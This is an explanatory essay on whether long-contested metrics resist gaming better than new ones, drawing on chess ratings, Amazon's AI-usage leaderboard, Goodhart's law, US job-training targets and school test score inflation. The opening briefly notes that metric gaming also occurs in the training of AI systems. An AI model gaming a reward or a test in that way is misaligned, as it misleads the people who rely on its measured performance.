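# Are newly invented metrics easier to game than long-contested ones?

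## What the claim says and how it could be tested

Gaming a metric means raising the number without improving the work behind it. People whose pay, rank or reputation depends on a number sometimes do this in offices, sports, public services and the training of AI systems. Economists, management scholars and philosophers have all tried to explain when gaming does serious damage. One claim is that years of dispute should make a metric harder to game than a newly invented one. People gamed a chess rating and a usage count at Amazon within a year of each other, and the two cases show why the claim is attractive and why it needs careful analysis.

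The International Chess Federation (FIDE) has rated players for more than fifty years. A win earns fewer points against a weaker opponent, but until October 2025 FIDE treated any rating gap above 400 points as exactly 400, so a top player gained at least 0.8 of a point per win. In September 2025 the American grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura, then second in the world, entered the Iowa Open and the Louisiana State Championship. He won all 11 of his games against opponents rated as low as 1800 and gained nine points, according to Chess.com's *FIDE Scraps 400-Point Rule For 2650+ Players, 'Triggered By Nakamura'* (2025). He broke no rule, and his main purpose was to complete the 40 games he needed for a place in the Candidates Tournament, which decides who challenges for the world title. Magnus Carlsen, the world number one, called the approach shameless and added that the system could do with some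 fixing.

FIDE fixed the rule within weeks. It now counts the full rating gap for every player rated 2650 or above, about 70 people. These players gain 0.1 of a point or nothing for beating a very weak opponent and lose about five points for a draw. On his next trip of this kind, Nakamura won five games and drew one in Canada and lost 3.4 points, according to *Keymer Storms To No. 4, Gukesh Back in Top 10* (2025). If all six opponents were rated more than 400 points below him, he would have lost about 0.2 points under the old rule.

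Amazon used its count of tokens, the fragments of text that a language model reads and writes, for a shorter time. An internal leaderboard called Kirorank ranked employees by their use of AI tools, and Tech Newsday's *Amazon shuts down internal AI leaderboard* (2026) mentions badges as rewards. *Amazon warns against tokenmaxxing* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that employees set AI agents to work on meaningless tasks to inflate their counts. Some admitted to 404 Media that they had cheated, one of them after managers complained of too little AI use. Amazon had told staff that the counts would not affect performance reviews, but *That doesn’t sound very healthy* (Roytburg, 2026) cites employees who worried that managers watched them anyway. Amazon closed the leaderboard in May 2026, saying that it had achieved its purpose of encouraging AI use. Several employees suspected that the cheating and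 the computing bill were bigger reasons.

The old metric was repaired and the new one scrapped, much as one would expect if the claim were true, but the details fit less neatly. FIDE had reopened the chess loophole in March 2024, when it restored the 400-point rule for all games to stop ratings from sinking. Emil Sutovsky, FIDE's chief executive, said that at least five other players above 2650 had been exploiting the rule since then. *October 2025 FIDE Ratings* (2025) counts the October change as the third to that rule in three years. The grandmaster David Howell called the change short-sighted because he expected players who make their living from open tournaments to suffer for one man's choices. Le360's *World chess body FIDE overhauls World Cup, Candidates qualification* reports that FIDE has since abolished the rating place in the Candidates for the 2028 event. This removes a reward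 for a high rating but does not change the rating itself.

Amazon's number also had some value. In an October memo that Osmonbekov describes, one of the company's senior engineers called token counts and lines of code "deeply flawed" measures of productivity and warned against turning them into targets. But the engineer also wrote that the company's measures of AI adoption still correlate well with the outputs that matter.

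### Goodhart's law and its variants

A metric is a rule that turns performance into a number. It becomes a target when someone attaches rewards or penalties to it, as Amazon did with badges and FIDE did with a place in the Candidates Tournament. Gaming a metric means raising it without a matching improvement in what its designers wanted to measure, and it need not involve cheating. Validity is how closely the metric tracks that quality, usually expressed as a correlation, where 1 means perfect tracking and 0 means none. A repair is a change to a metric's rules or data to block a known way of gaming it.

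The best-known statement of the problem comes from the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in 1975, about British monetary policy, that an observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for purposes of control. Most people know a later and blunter wording: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Campbell's law, from the social scientist Donald Campbell, adds that heavy reliance on a social indicator also distorts the activity that the indicator monitors. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, separated four mechanisms that these sayings run together:

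- Regressional: an imperfect metric contains noise, so picking the highest scores also picks the luckiest errors.
- Extremal: at extreme scores, the relation between metric and goal may differ from the one that held among ordinary scores.
- Causal: the person in charge intervenes in a way that breaks the link between metric and goal.
- Adversarial: other people, with aims of their own, exploit the metric.

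Conflict over a metric can help most against adversarial effects, because rivals and rule-makers can catch or outmanoeuvre the people who cause them. An old metric also has a longer record of high scores, so someone may already have seen what happens at the extremes. Manheim and Garrabrant regard regressional effects as unavoidable for any inexact metric. Argument between rivals doesn't remove the noise that causes them, although better measurement can reduce it.

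### Four properties of a long-contested metric

"Long-contested" combines four properties: the metric has been in use for years, the stakes are high, some people lose when others game it, and someone repairs it. A metric can have any of these without the rest. The chess rating has all four. The points Nakamura gained in Louisiana could have taken a place in the Candidates from another grandmaster, so his rivals had a reason to watch and object, and FIDE had the authority to act. Kirorank lasted a short time and offered badges. A colleague who fell in the rankings lost little, and Amazon, which paid for the wasted computing, found it simpler to close the leaderboard than to fix it.

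*The Performance Paradox in the Public Sector* (Van Thiel and Leeuw, 2002) retells a case from the British National Health Service in which these properties did not occur together. The service set a two-year limit on the wait for an operation, and the average recorded wait fell. But the wait was counted only from the first hospital consultation, and hospitals had postponed the consultations, so patients waited as long as before. The stakes were high and many people lost out, but they neither kept the statistics nor decided when counting began. People who lose from gaming can protect a metric only if they can see the gaming and have some way to challenge it.

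A metric can also be contested in a way that does harm. Public programmes often have conflicting goals, and politicians and managers dispute what to measure and which indicators to use. Van Thiel and Leeuw list this among the causes of bad measurement. Chess players, by contrast, broadly agree on what a rating is for and argue over who collected points too easily. This second kind of dispute could plausibly make a metric harder to game. A metric's contestation history here means its record of people pursuing it for reward, opponents challenging it and somebody repairing it.

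### Why an old metric might hold up better

The designer of a new metric tests it on people who have no reason to game it, reports how well it tracks quality, and attaches the reward afterwards. An old metric is measured on people who have been gaming it all along, so its correlation with quality already reflects the damage they do. Comparing the two figures directly therefore favors the new metric. This is a good reason to distrust launch figures, but it gives less reassurance about the old metric's future, because its correlation reflects the stakes at the time of measurement, and someone may raise them.

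A second argument is that repairing a metric makes it harder to game. Before October 2025, any player rated above 2650 could collect 0.8 rating points per easy win; now such a player has to find another method. If repairs continue, the easiest tricks disappear first, and those that remain take more skill, money or risk. How far this goes depends on whether each repair removes more ways to game the metric than it creates. FIDE's restoration of the 400-point rule in 2024 shows that fixing one fault can create another.

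Old metrics could be better on average even if no metric improves with age, because organisations drop bad ones, as Amazon dropped Kirorank. Metrics still in use after several decades have survived this selection, while recent ones have yet to go through it. For anyone choosing a metric, this selection gives no reason to think that a weak new one would improve if its owners kept it for twenty years. It may also favour the wrong metrics, since organisations sometimes keep a metric because it is cheap, because everyone's records use it, or because it makes the people being scored look good.

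### Why age might make things worse

A long-lived metric gives people years to fix it, but also years to find ways to game it. Those tricks can then spread, because they are easier to copy than to find. Sutovsky's five other grandmasters fit this pattern, though it is unknown whether they copied one another or read the same rulebook.

A larger body of work concerns metrics that become less informative over time. Marshall Meyer and Vipin Gupta, in "The Performance Paradox" (1994), argued that performance measures tend to lose their connection with performance as people use them. Van Thiel and Leeuw summarise the four processes involved. In positive learning, everyone becomes good at the task, so the metric can no longer identify bad performers. In perverse learning, people discover what the metric counts and put their effort there, which is gaming. Selection removes the poor performers, so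 those who remain look alike. Suppression means that people ignore real differences in performance. The three processes other than perverse learning would make a metric less informative even if nobody gamed it.

The general result in Meyer (2003), *The running down of performance measures*, is that improvement in what an organisation measures usually shrinks the differences between performers, whether or not the underlying performance has improved, so managers have to keep replacing measures that have run down. The book that contains this chapter, Meyer's *Rethinking Performance Measurement* (2002), charts the spread of batting averages in major league baseball, emergency shutdowns at the ten best and ten worst nuclear plants, and the yields of money-market funds. Baseball is the most relevant example here because the batting average is old and public, players compete hard to raise it, and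 a hit is hard to fake in front of the other team. Such a measure can resist gaming very well and still become worse at telling players apart.

An old metric can also go wrong because conditions change. The share of crimes that the Dutch police solved, an internationally established indicator, fell while more offenders were being arrested and punished. Wiebrens and Essers, two Dutch researchers whose work Van Thiel and Leeuw report, found that crime had become more violent, which the indicator did not measure, and that more offenders were acting in groups, so each arrest solved fewer crimes. They blamed the indicator for the discrepancy and wanted it replaced.

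The remaining argument is that maximising a metric does harm only when there is a trade-off. John Wentworth points out at the start of his essay *Constructing Goodhart* that if a metric equals the goal plus noise of roughly constant size, maximising the metric still tends to raise the goal. He illustrates the trade-off with the old story of Soviet nail factories whose managers had to maximise the number of nails and produced vast quantities of tiny useless ones. The value of the output depends on the number, size and strength of the nails. If the moulds are absurdly large to begin with, smaller moulds give more nails and better ones, so the count is a good guide. But improvements without a downside are easy to agree on, so a working factory has usually made them already. The changes still available improve one thing by making another worse. Economists call this position Pareto-optimal, and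 from there any further increase in the count must make something else worse. If the factory had been making too few nails, the value of the output may still rise for a while before it starts to fall.

A reader's comment on the essay reduces this to two variables. Suppose that value is x + y, and that limited resources keep x² + y² at or below 2. The highest possible value is 2, at x = y = 1. Someone who can measure only x will raise it to √2 and let y drop to zero, for a value of about 1.41. Whether that is a loss depends on the starting point. A factory that began at x = y = 0.5, with a value of 1, gains from maximizing x alone, while one that began at the optimum loses almost a third of its value.

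Neth's philosophy paper *Against Proxy Optimization* proves that maximising a metric eventually leaves things worse than doing nothing would have if two conditions hold. The metric must omit some feature that is currently above its lowest possible level, and every attainable situation with that feature at its lowest level must be worse than today's. The theorem doesn't specify how long this takes. Neth also considers changing the metric whenever it starts to fail, but finds this demanding because even the modest version requires someone to know, without relying on the metric, whether true value is rising or falling.

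This argument counts mostly against old metrics. Years of optimizing a metric use up the improvements that make nothing else worse, so pushing an old metric further is more likely to worsen something nobody measures. But Wentworth expects most real systems to be near a Pareto optimum already, and in such a system improving even a brand-new metric involves trade-offs from the start, which weakens the case against old ones.

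### A worked example

Suppose true quality varies across people with variance 1, and a metric equals quality plus noise plus gaming, where noise and gaming are independent of quality and of each other. The metric's correlation with quality is then 1/√(1 + noise variance + gaming variance).

| Metric | Noise variance | Gaming variance | Correlation with quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| New, at launch | 0.25 | 0 | 0.89 |
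| New, once people game it | 0.25 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Old, in steady use | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.75 |

The new metric has half the noise of the old one and measures quality clearly better at launch, but it does worse once people have learned to game it. If all the quantities follow normal distributions, a person who scores two points above average on the new metric at launch is, on average, 1.6 points above average in quality. After gaming, the same score implies 0.89 points, compared with 1.11 for that score on the old metric.

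The metric that is better now may also be the one that will fall further. Suppose gaming of the new metric stops at a variance of 0.5, which lowers its correlation from 0.89 to 0.76. The old metric, which would have started at 0.82 with no gaming, has fallen much less, but the new one is still very slightly ahead. The two would tie if the new metric's gaming variance reached 0.55. New metrics could therefore be easier to game without the old one being the better choice.

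The result also depends on its assumptions, three of which matter for interpreting real evidence. The first is that the stakes on the old metric stay constant. If higher rewards push its gaming variance from 0.3 to 1, its correlation falls to 0.63, below that of the new metric under the same pressure. The second is that gaming is unrelated to quality. If weak performers game more, so that gaming and quality have a covariance of −0.5, the new metric's correlation falls to 0.45 instead of 0.67. If strong performers game more, with a covariance of +0.5, it falls only to 0.83. The third is that the amount of gaming varies. If everyone games by the same amount, every score rises but the ranking and the correlation stay the same, so the correlation does not reveal that the higher average reflects gaming rather than progress.

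The third assumption is that people continue to differ in quality as much as before. If training or selection cuts the variance of true quality from 1 to 0.25, the old metric's correlation with true quality drops from 0.75 to 0.49, even without any increase in gaming. This is a small example of what Meyer calls running down, and it shows that a falling correlation alone doesn't prove gaming.

### What to ask of each case

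The useful version of the claim is that, at similar stakes, metrics that have been contested for longer should lose less validity when pressure on them rises. A clean test would track several old and new metrics from before the pressure rose until well after, comparing each with a second measure of the same quality that carries no reward. Few real episodes have such a second measure, and in most of them age, stakes, opponents and repairs all vary at once. When an old metric does well, just one of these factors may be responsible.

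Four questions help to distinguish them. How old is the metric, counting from when someone first attached a reward to it? Who loses when others game it, and can they tell? Who repairs it, and do they have a stake in leaving it alone? How much effort or money does it take to move the number, compared with the reward for moving it?

The effort and risk involved in gaming a metric should be listed as a separate factor because they could protect even a metric with no history. An Amazon employee could raise a token count by leaving an agent running at the company's expense. To gain nine points, Nakamura had to play in two tournaments and win 11 games without a draw or loss. Even under the old rule, a single draw would have lost him more than four of those points.

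## Job-training targets: a statistic before and after money is attached

The Job Training Partnership Act (JTPA) governed American federal job training for disadvantaged people from the early 1980s until 2000. It is one of the few cases with a second, unrewarded measure of quality. Local training centres earned extra money for getting trainees into work, and in the late 1980s, 16 of them took part in a randomised experiment that measured how much the training raised people's earnings. Economists could therefore compare the job placements the government rewarded with the earnings gains it wanted.

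### How the targets worked

The act told the Department of Labor to judge more than 620 centres by their return on investment in human capital, meaning the skills that raise a person's earnings. That required knowing what trainees would have earned without training. *Making Government Accountable* (Courty and Marschke, 2003) reports that the experiment that estimated this took seven years and, by one estimate, cost over $21 million. The department settled for outcomes it could count quickly. The most important was the employment rate at termination. Of the trainees whose cases a centre officially closed ("terminated") during the year, this was the share who had a job on the day of closing. Other measures covered wages on that day and the centre's spending per trainee placed in work.

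Centres earned awards by beating a standard. *The JTPA Incentive System* (Courty and Marschke, 2011) gives a worked example from 1987. The department started from an employment rate of 62.4%, which about three-quarters of centres had exceeded in the previous two years. It then adjusted this figure for local unemployment and the mix of people each centre trained, lowering the standard to 56.6% for the centre in the example. The average award that year equalled 7% of a centre's budget, and the largest 57%. Managers could spend up to 30% of an award on staff pay, but there is little evidence that they paid large bonuses. A bigger budget and a good reputation were rewards in themselves, and local politicians liked to boast of the awards.

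### Choosing the day that counts

Job training has no natural end date, so the rules let a centre keep a case open for up to 90 days after the trainee's last service. Courty and Marschke (2004), in *An Empirical Investigation of Gaming Responses to Explicit Performance Incentives*, studied how centres used this freedom. If a trainee had a job when training ended, the centre did best to close the case at once, because about a quarter of such people had left that job three months later. If the trainee was unemployed, the centre did best to wait until the day the person found work or, failing that, day 90. On average, centres did this, which raised their measured employment rate to 58.3%, from the 47.0% they would have reported on the last day of training.

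Courty and Marschke found in the records that, at the end of the financial year, centres closed unemployed trainees' cases sooner when they were far above or far below the standard. This is hard to explain by the purpose of the 90 days, which the department meant to give staff time to help people find work, because a trainee's need for help does not depend on how close the centre is to its target. The pattern does fit a centre trying to protect its award. Suppose a centre with a standard of 64% reaches the last day of June having closed 100 cases, 66 of them with jobs, and has ten unemployed trainees whose cases are still open. It can close three of those cases and finish at 64.1%, but a fourth would take it to 63.5%, so it keeps the other seven open until July. A centre with 75 successes can close all ten and still meet the standard, which keeps those cases out of next year's figures. A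 centre with only 60 has already missed its award, so it should close all ten as well.

Courty and Marschke reserve the word "gaming" for responses that waste resources. They call harmless adjustments, which might include changing a date on a form, accounting manipulation. They concluded that the way centres timed their closings did waste resources, and *The Performance of Performance Standards* (Heckman, Heinrich and colleagues, 2011) summarises their evidence. Centres that timed their closings most aggressively produced the smallest earnings gains. Centres were also more likely to cut training short in June, and people who trained in June gained less. The first result could mean only that badly run centres both timed closings aggressively and produced small gains. The June results point more directly to the deadline, though people who train in early summer may differ from other trainees.

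### A poor proxy even without gaming

Even without gaming, the employment rate would have been a poor measure of what the training achieved, because it counts people who would have found work anyway. *Do Job Corps performance measures track program impacts?* (2008) shows this in a federal programme for disadvantaged young people. Participants at high-scoring centres had better outcomes, but so did comparable people in the experiment's control group. The centres' scores were not associated with the effect of their training.

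Heckman, Heinrich and Smith (2011), in *Do Short-Run Performance Measures Predict Long-Run Impacts?*, asked the same question about JTPA. The experiment had randomly split accepted applicants into a group that could enrol and a control group that was barred from enrolling for 18 months. Comparing the two gives the average effect of training on a group, but not the effect on an individual, so the economists formed 43 overlapping subgroups based on characteristics such as age, education, welfare receipt and training centre. They estimated the effect of training in each subgroup and checked whether those with the best short-run outcomes had also gained the most.

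The performance measures mostly had not tracked the program's effects. Among women, 15 of the 16 coefficients linking a measure to an effect on earnings or employment were negative. Each extra dollar of hourly wage at termination was associated with an earnings gain about $578 smaller over 18 months, although this narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The measures did better among men. Men's employment at termination was associated with larger earnings gains over 18 months, but it explained less than 8% of the variation between subgroups. No measure explained more than 13% of the variation in any effect for either sex.

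This weakness is partly statistical, because the estimated gains are imprecise, which limits how much of their variation any measure could explain. But four of the six other studies that Heckman and colleagues review reached much the same conclusion, and the other two had mixed results. The most favourable study looked at a project that trained everyone for the same job, home health aide.

These correlations are not entirely free of gaming. The economists rebuilt the measures from trainee surveys instead of the centres' reports, and they counted any job held within 30 days of termination, which makes the exact date less important. But they still had to use termination dates that the centres had chosen while the targets were in force. Even so, the measures' weak link with the effects of training is not in itself evidence of gaming.

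### The before-and-after test

Courty and Marschke (2008), in *A General Test for Distortions in Performance Measures*, proposed distinguishing a poor proxy from a gamed one by comparing the measure's correlation with the true goal before and after it becomes a target. Before a reward is attached, staff have little reason to manipulate the number, so the correlation shows how good a proxy it is. Afterward, staff want to raise the number in the easiest way, but the measure's definition and built-in flaws are the same. Because those flaws are present in both periods, they can't explain a fall in the correlation. If it falls and nothing else has changed, the cause must be how staff responded to the reward.

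A fall in the correlation does not prove that the response was wasteful, because staff may be putting more effort into useful work but in the wrong proportions. *Testing for Distortions in Performance Measures* (Sloof and van Praag, 2014) handles this with a second statistic, the covariance, which also measures how far two quantities move together but does not shrink merely because one of them becomes more spread out. If the covariance falls too, and the overall incentives are at least as strong as before, the extra score comes partly from effort that reduces true value.

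In the earlier worked example, gaming unrelated to quality cut the new metric's correlation with quality from 0.89 to 0.67 but left their covariance at 1. If every unit of gaming had also destroyed half a unit of value, the metric's covariance with value would have fallen to 0.5 and its correlation with value to 0.30.

Courty and Marschke applied their test when JTPA introduced a new set of measures, based on employment and earnings in the three months after termination. They found some evidence of distortion, which Sloof and van Praag describe as weak support. This evidence is less decisive than the timing study, possibly because the correlation misses any gaming that all centres do equally, or because a measure that starts with almost no relation to the goal has little validity to lose.

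The test also assumes that nothing else changed, which is a problem when organisations choose their own measures. Sloof and van Praag studied American companies that began to pay executives by Economic Value Added, a measure of profit after a charge for the capital used. A company might adopt the measure just when it happens to track shareholder returns unusually well, and the correlation would then fall even if nobody gamed it. To account for this, Sloof and van Praag compared the adopters with similar companies that had not adopted it, and still found signs of gaming. These signs appeared even though economists had discussed the idea behind the measure for well over a century.

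### Launch, discovery and revision

The designers of a measure work far from the training centres, while staff learn from daily practice what changes the number. Courty and Marschke's 2003 paper describes the resulting cycle, in which the department launches a measure, staff learn to game it, the department finds out and changes the rules, and staff look for a new method. A trial before launch can't prevent this. If choosing the right termination date is easier than training people well, the centres with the highest employment rates may be those whose training has the least effect. Courty and Marschke conclude that the only way to identify a good measure is to try it out.

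The first revision dealt with delays in closing cases, a practice that began before the awards. JTPA's predecessor had introduced similar measures shortly before it ended, with no money attached and no time limit on open cases. Some participants stayed enrolled for two or three years after their last contact with the programme, apparently because closing their cases would have recorded failures. The 90-day rule ended these long delays but still allowed shorter ones. This history complicates the before-and-after test, since staff may start to manipulate a number before any money is attached to it.

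Between 1988 and 1992 the department gradually replaced the measures taken at termination with the three-month follow-up measures. Centres could no longer simply pick a day on which the trainee had a job, and one of the new measures counted all the weeks worked over the three months. Courty and Marschke then surveyed managers by telephone. Nine of the 11 who answered the relevant question said that staff had begun to monitor trainees until the follow-up date. One centre called trainees in weeks 2, 6, 10 and 13, and others offered childcare, transport or clothing allowances. All said that contact stopped after the third month.

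Training agencies now focused on a later date, but their new tactics at least helped people stay in work for a while. A 2002 study by Marschke, which Heckman and colleagues summarise in their book, found that the change also seemed to encourage more intensive training, the kind that raises long-term earnings. But in the subgroup analysis, outcomes three months after termination usually predicted the effects of training even less well than outcomes on the day of termination, so a revision can make a measure harder to game without making it a better proxy. Courty and Marschke suggested measuring employment on a random day within a long window, much as tax authorities choose returns to audit at random.

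Removing the cost measure seems to have done harm. Officials believed that rewarding low spending per placement discouraged longer training, so they began to phase the measure out in 1990 and banned it after 1992. Centres responded by offering more vocational classes, the longest and most expensive of the main kinds of training. Marschke found that earnings gains fell because these classes produced the smallest gains. The companies that sold the classes had lobbied for the change. According to the book, the successor programme brought cost measures back.

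That successor, under the Workforce Investment Act (WIA), took over in 2000 and moved the measurement to six months after training. It also surveyed trainees and employers on how satisfied they were. To discourage cream skimming, or enrolling people who are likely to find jobs anyway, it compared trainees' earnings before and after the programme. But people often enter training just after their earnings have dipped, and many of them would have earned more later without any help. Selection remained a problem. In 2002 the General Accounting Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, concluded that the need to meet targets "may be the driving factor" in who received services.

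Courty and Marschke see these twenty years as a record of learning and suggest that performance measures may need time to work. They admit that politics or lobbying could explain some of the changes, though they found no evidence of this for the ones they studied, apart from the lobbying over cost. Their evidence is mainly that each revision made certain tricks harder. They did not measure after every revision whether the numbers tracked the effects of training more closely, so the evidence that gaming became harder is stronger than the evidence that the measures became more valid.

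The repairs were also slow, perhaps because few of the people harmed by the gaming could see it. A trainee could not know why a case stayed open. Rival centres had more reason to object in states such as New Jersey, which ranked centres against each other for awards, but they probably could not inspect each other's files. Most of the pressure for change came from the department, federal auditors and researchers.

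The Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act of 2014 replaced WIA and set six main indicators. Three are employment in the second quarter after a participant leaves, employment in the fourth quarter, and median earnings in the second. The others cover qualifications, measurable gains in skills and how well the programme serves employers. A participant still counts as having left only after 90 days without services, but the exit is then backdated to the last day of service. A centre can therefore no longer improve its figures by leaving an inactive case open until the person finds a job, although it can delay the exit by continuing to provide services.

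## School tests: scores that rise with a test's age and fall when it is replaced

While federal officials kept revising the job-training measures, many American school districts gave children the same commercial test year after year. By the late 1980s almost every state could report that its pupils scored above the national average, which cannot be true of all of them if the average is up to date. *What is the Sawtooth Effect?* (Newton, 2020) describes what usually happened when a state changed tests. The state's average rank rose for several years, dropped sharply when the state switched to another publisher's test of the same subjects, and then began to rise again, forming a sawtooth shape on a graph. Daniel Koretz, a testing researcher at the RAND Corporation, told Education Week (2000) that the pattern was "pretty much universal".

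Score inflation is a rise in scores on one test that does not appear on other tests of the same skill. Researchers detect it with an audit, in which they give pupils a second test on the same subject that carries no reward. AI researchers later did something similar when they built new test sets for old benchmarks.

### A district that changed its test

Koretz, Linn and colleagues (1991), in *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement*, audited a large, poor urban district under a promise of anonymity. The district used one multiple-choice test until spring 1986, then switched to a similar one from another series. It published every school's median score, and people there considered the stakes high. In 1990 the researchers gave the old test to 840 third-graders in 36 schools. These pupils were slightly stronger than their schoolmates, so the researchers adjusted the results to represent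 the whole school.

The scores are grade equivalents. A score of 3.7 is typical of a pupil seven months into third grade, so a difference of 0.1 is one school month. The table gives the score of the median school.

| | Old test, 1986 | New test, 1987 | New test, 1990 | Old test again, 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 4.25 | 3.7 | 4.3 | 3.83 |
| Reading | 3.8 | 3.0 | 3.1 | 3.4 |

In maths, scores fell by about half a school year when the test changed and had recovered by 1990. But on the old test, the third-graders of 1990 were about four months behind those of 1986, although the two groups looked equally good at maths in the published results.

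The gap between the two tests in 1990 was larger than it appeared, because the old test's publisher had set its national norms seven years earlier, when the average was easier to reach. With newer norms, the old test's 1990 median was 3.7, six months below the new test's. Of the 36 schools, five scored at least a year lower on the old test than on the new one, including one that scored more than three years lower.

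That adjusted figure of 3.7 matches the median school's score on the new test in 1987, its first year. The two scales are not identical, so the match may be partly luck, but teachers had not spent the previous years preparing pupils for either test. The simplest reading is that maths achievement barely changed between 1987 and 1990, and that most of the six-month recovery was specific to the new test.

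Reading scores fell by eight months in 1987 and rose by only one month over the next three years. In 1990 the median school did about equally well on both reading tests once the norms were comparable. This fits the idea of score inflation, since scores that have hardly risen have had little chance to become inflated. The reading results also show that scores do not always recover after a change of test.

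### How teaching narrows

A test can cover only part of a subject. If it covers the same part every year, teachers can learn which part. Suppose a subject consists of 100 equally important skills and a test always covers the same 40. At first, pupils know half of the tested skills and half of the rest, so their score of 50% accurately measures what they know. Their teachers then shift lessons toward the tested skills, until pupils know 32 of those 40 but only 18 of the other 60. They still know 50 skills in all, but their score is 80%.

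If the district now buys a test of 40 skills chosen afresh from the 100, pupils can expect to score 50% again, even though they have forgotten nothing. A few years later, teachers have adjusted and pupils know 32 of the new 40, so the score is back at 80%. But these pupils would score only about 50% on the old test, because only about 16 of its skills are also on the new one. The district's maths results followed the same pattern, with a drop, a recovery and a poor score on the old test.

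The same rise in scores can include some real learning. If pupils had learned the 32 tested skills and kept 24 of the others, they would know 56 skills in all. Scores would rise by 30 percentage points, and six of those points would reflect real learning.

Newton calls this shift of teaching time "reallocation" and distinguishes it from "coaching", in which pupils learn tricks that work only on a familiar type of question. Both are forms of gaming, though a teacher may do both believing that they help the pupils.

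### State tests and a national test

The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which the federal government has run since 1969, allows this kind of audit across whole states. A sample of schools takes part, and each pupil answers only some of the questions, so the assessment covers much more of a subject than one pupil could in the time available. No pupil, teacher or school receives a score.

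Much more depended on Texas's own test, the Texas Assessment of Academic Skills. Pupils had to pass it to graduate from high school, and the results affected how teachers and principals were evaluated and in some cases their pay. Scores rose so fast that people spoke of a "Texas miracle". *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* (Klein, Hamilton and colleagues, 2000) compared these gains with those on NAEP, using effect sizes, which are the change in the average score divided by the standard deviation of pupils' scores. For comparison, the difference in third-grade reading between small and large classes in Tennessee was about 0.25.

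Between 1994 and 1998, reading scores among Texas fourth-graders rose by 0.31 to 0.49 on the state test, depending on the ethnic group. On NAEP they rose by 0.13 for white pupils and 0.15 for pupils of colour, about as much as in the country as a whole. Texas did best in fourth-grade maths, where its NAEP scores rose by 0.25 to 0.43 between 1992 and 1996, well above the national trend. Even there, the gains on the state test were much larger. By 1998 the gap between black and white pupils was about half as large on the state test as on NAEP, where it had widened slightly.

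Klein and colleagues also gave three other tests to about 2,000 fifth-graders in 20 Texas schools. Schools that did well on one of these tests tended to do well on the others, with correlations between school averages of 0.71 to 0.88. But school averages on the state maths test had a correlation of only 0.02 with those on the other maths test. Among individual pupils, the correlation was a more ordinary 0.46. With only 20 schools, even a true correlation of about 0.4 could produce the school-level figure by chance, so it does not establish a near-total loss of validity. The schools were also not representative of Texas, and the researchers declined to generalise from them.

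Some Texas pupils had reached the maximum score on the state test. This is an example of the performance paradox, in which a measure no longer distinguishes between good performers. This ceiling could explain part of the narrower ethnic gap, but not why scores rose more on the state test than on NAEP, because a ceiling limits gains.

Kentucky's results show that early score inflation does not rule out real progress later. The state promised teachers money for higher scores on its own test, as Education Week (1998) reported. Koretz and Sheila Barron examined the gains in RAND's *The Validity of Gains in Scores on the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System* (1998). According to a summary in Ofqual's *An investigation into the ‘Sawtooth Effect’ in GCSE and AS/A level assessments* (2016), reading scores rose over the test's first two years with no increase on the national test, NAEP.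 Kentucky's fourth-graders then improved on NAEP reading between 1994 and 1998. Critics suspected that this gain came from excluding more pupils with disabilities. According to Hoff's *Ky.'s 1998 NAEP Gains Declared Statistically Significant* (1999), a researcher who allowed for the exclusions found the gain as large as first reported.

NAEP is older than either state test and seems to have stayed more trustworthy. This is weak evidence that age protects a test, because schools had almost nothing to gain from raising their NAEP results, so nobody has put it under similar pressure. Its broad coverage would also make narrow teaching harder, but broad coverage would protect a new test just as well.

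The most recent large comparison, *Two Watches* (reardon, Ho and Min, 2026), covers state tests and NAEP from 2009 to 2024. It uses only periods in which a state left its test unchanged, and it excludes the pandemic years. State scores rose by about 0.05 of a standard deviation more than NAEP scores in each two-year period. Earlier studies put the difference at 0.08, both in four states in the 1990s and in 26 states between 2003 and 2005. A gap of 0.05 is small, but on a test kept for ten years it would add up to a quarter of a standard deviation. It can also change the direction of a trend. In the periods studied after 2015, state scores rose by an average of 0.03 every two years, while NAEP scores fell by 0.02.

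The state tests were still informative. After allowing for measurement error, reardon and colleagues estimated a correlation of 0.74 to 0.83 between changes on the state tests and changes on NAEP, so states that improved more on one usually improved more on the other. A correlation this high would be expected if inflation were similar in most states. They do not attribute the whole gap to inflation, since a state test may also be a closer match than NAEP to what the state's schools teach.

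Their figures give little support to the idea that scores inflate fastest on a new test. Many states adopted new tests around 2015, but the gap was 0.036 between 2015 and 2017 and 0.055 between 2017 and 2019. This is weak evidence because the two periods cover different sets of states, but it suggests that inflation can continue after the first few years.

### Predictable questions

Texas published its test questions after each round and wrote new ones for the next. This stopped pupils from memorising answers, but the new questions resembled the old ones in type, wording, graphics and content. Some schools hired outside contractors to help teachers and pupils prepare. Klein and colleagues thought this narrow preparation was a plausible cause of the gap with NAEP, though they had not tested that explanation.

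Later researchers looked at individual questions. Holcombe, Jennings and Koretz (2013), in *The roots of score inflation*, examined two states' tests for features that could let teachers inflate scores. Jennings and Bearak (2014), in *“Teaching to the Test” in the NCLB Era*, analysed maths and reading tests from three states under No Child Left Behind, the federal law that required annual testing. A few of the skills in each state's official standards accounted for a large share of the points, while the tests consistently left out others. Pupils did better on questions about skills that had carried more weight in earlier years. This suggests that teachers concentrated on the skills they expected to be tested, although they may have spent more time on those skills because they thought them important.

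A state can fix this by varying what it tests. New York's 2010 maths tests covered more topics and were less predictable than before, according to Chalkbeat's *Looking for the culprits behind tests' dropping standards*. In the invented example, testing a new random set of 40 skills each year would remove the reward for narrow teaching, because pupils who know 50 of the 100 skills can expect to score 50% whichever 50 their teachers choose. Writing new questions about the same 40 skills would not remove it.

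### Unfamiliar tests and real learning

Scores can drop on a new test even if the old scores were not inflated. Pupils who know the material may lose marks because the layout or type of question is unfamiliar, so the new test's first scores understate what they know. The district's 1987 drop of five and a half months in maths also reflected harder national norms, which may account for one or two of those months.

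One of two checks in the 1991 study was for motivation, since pupils might not try hard on a test that doesn't count. A few weeks after the official test, the researchers gave about 135 pupils a parallel form, with different questions of the same kind. Scores stayed within one school month of the official ones, so low effort is unlikely to explain the much larger gaps on other tests. Because the parallel form used different questions, the similar scores also show that pupils had not merely memorised particular questions.

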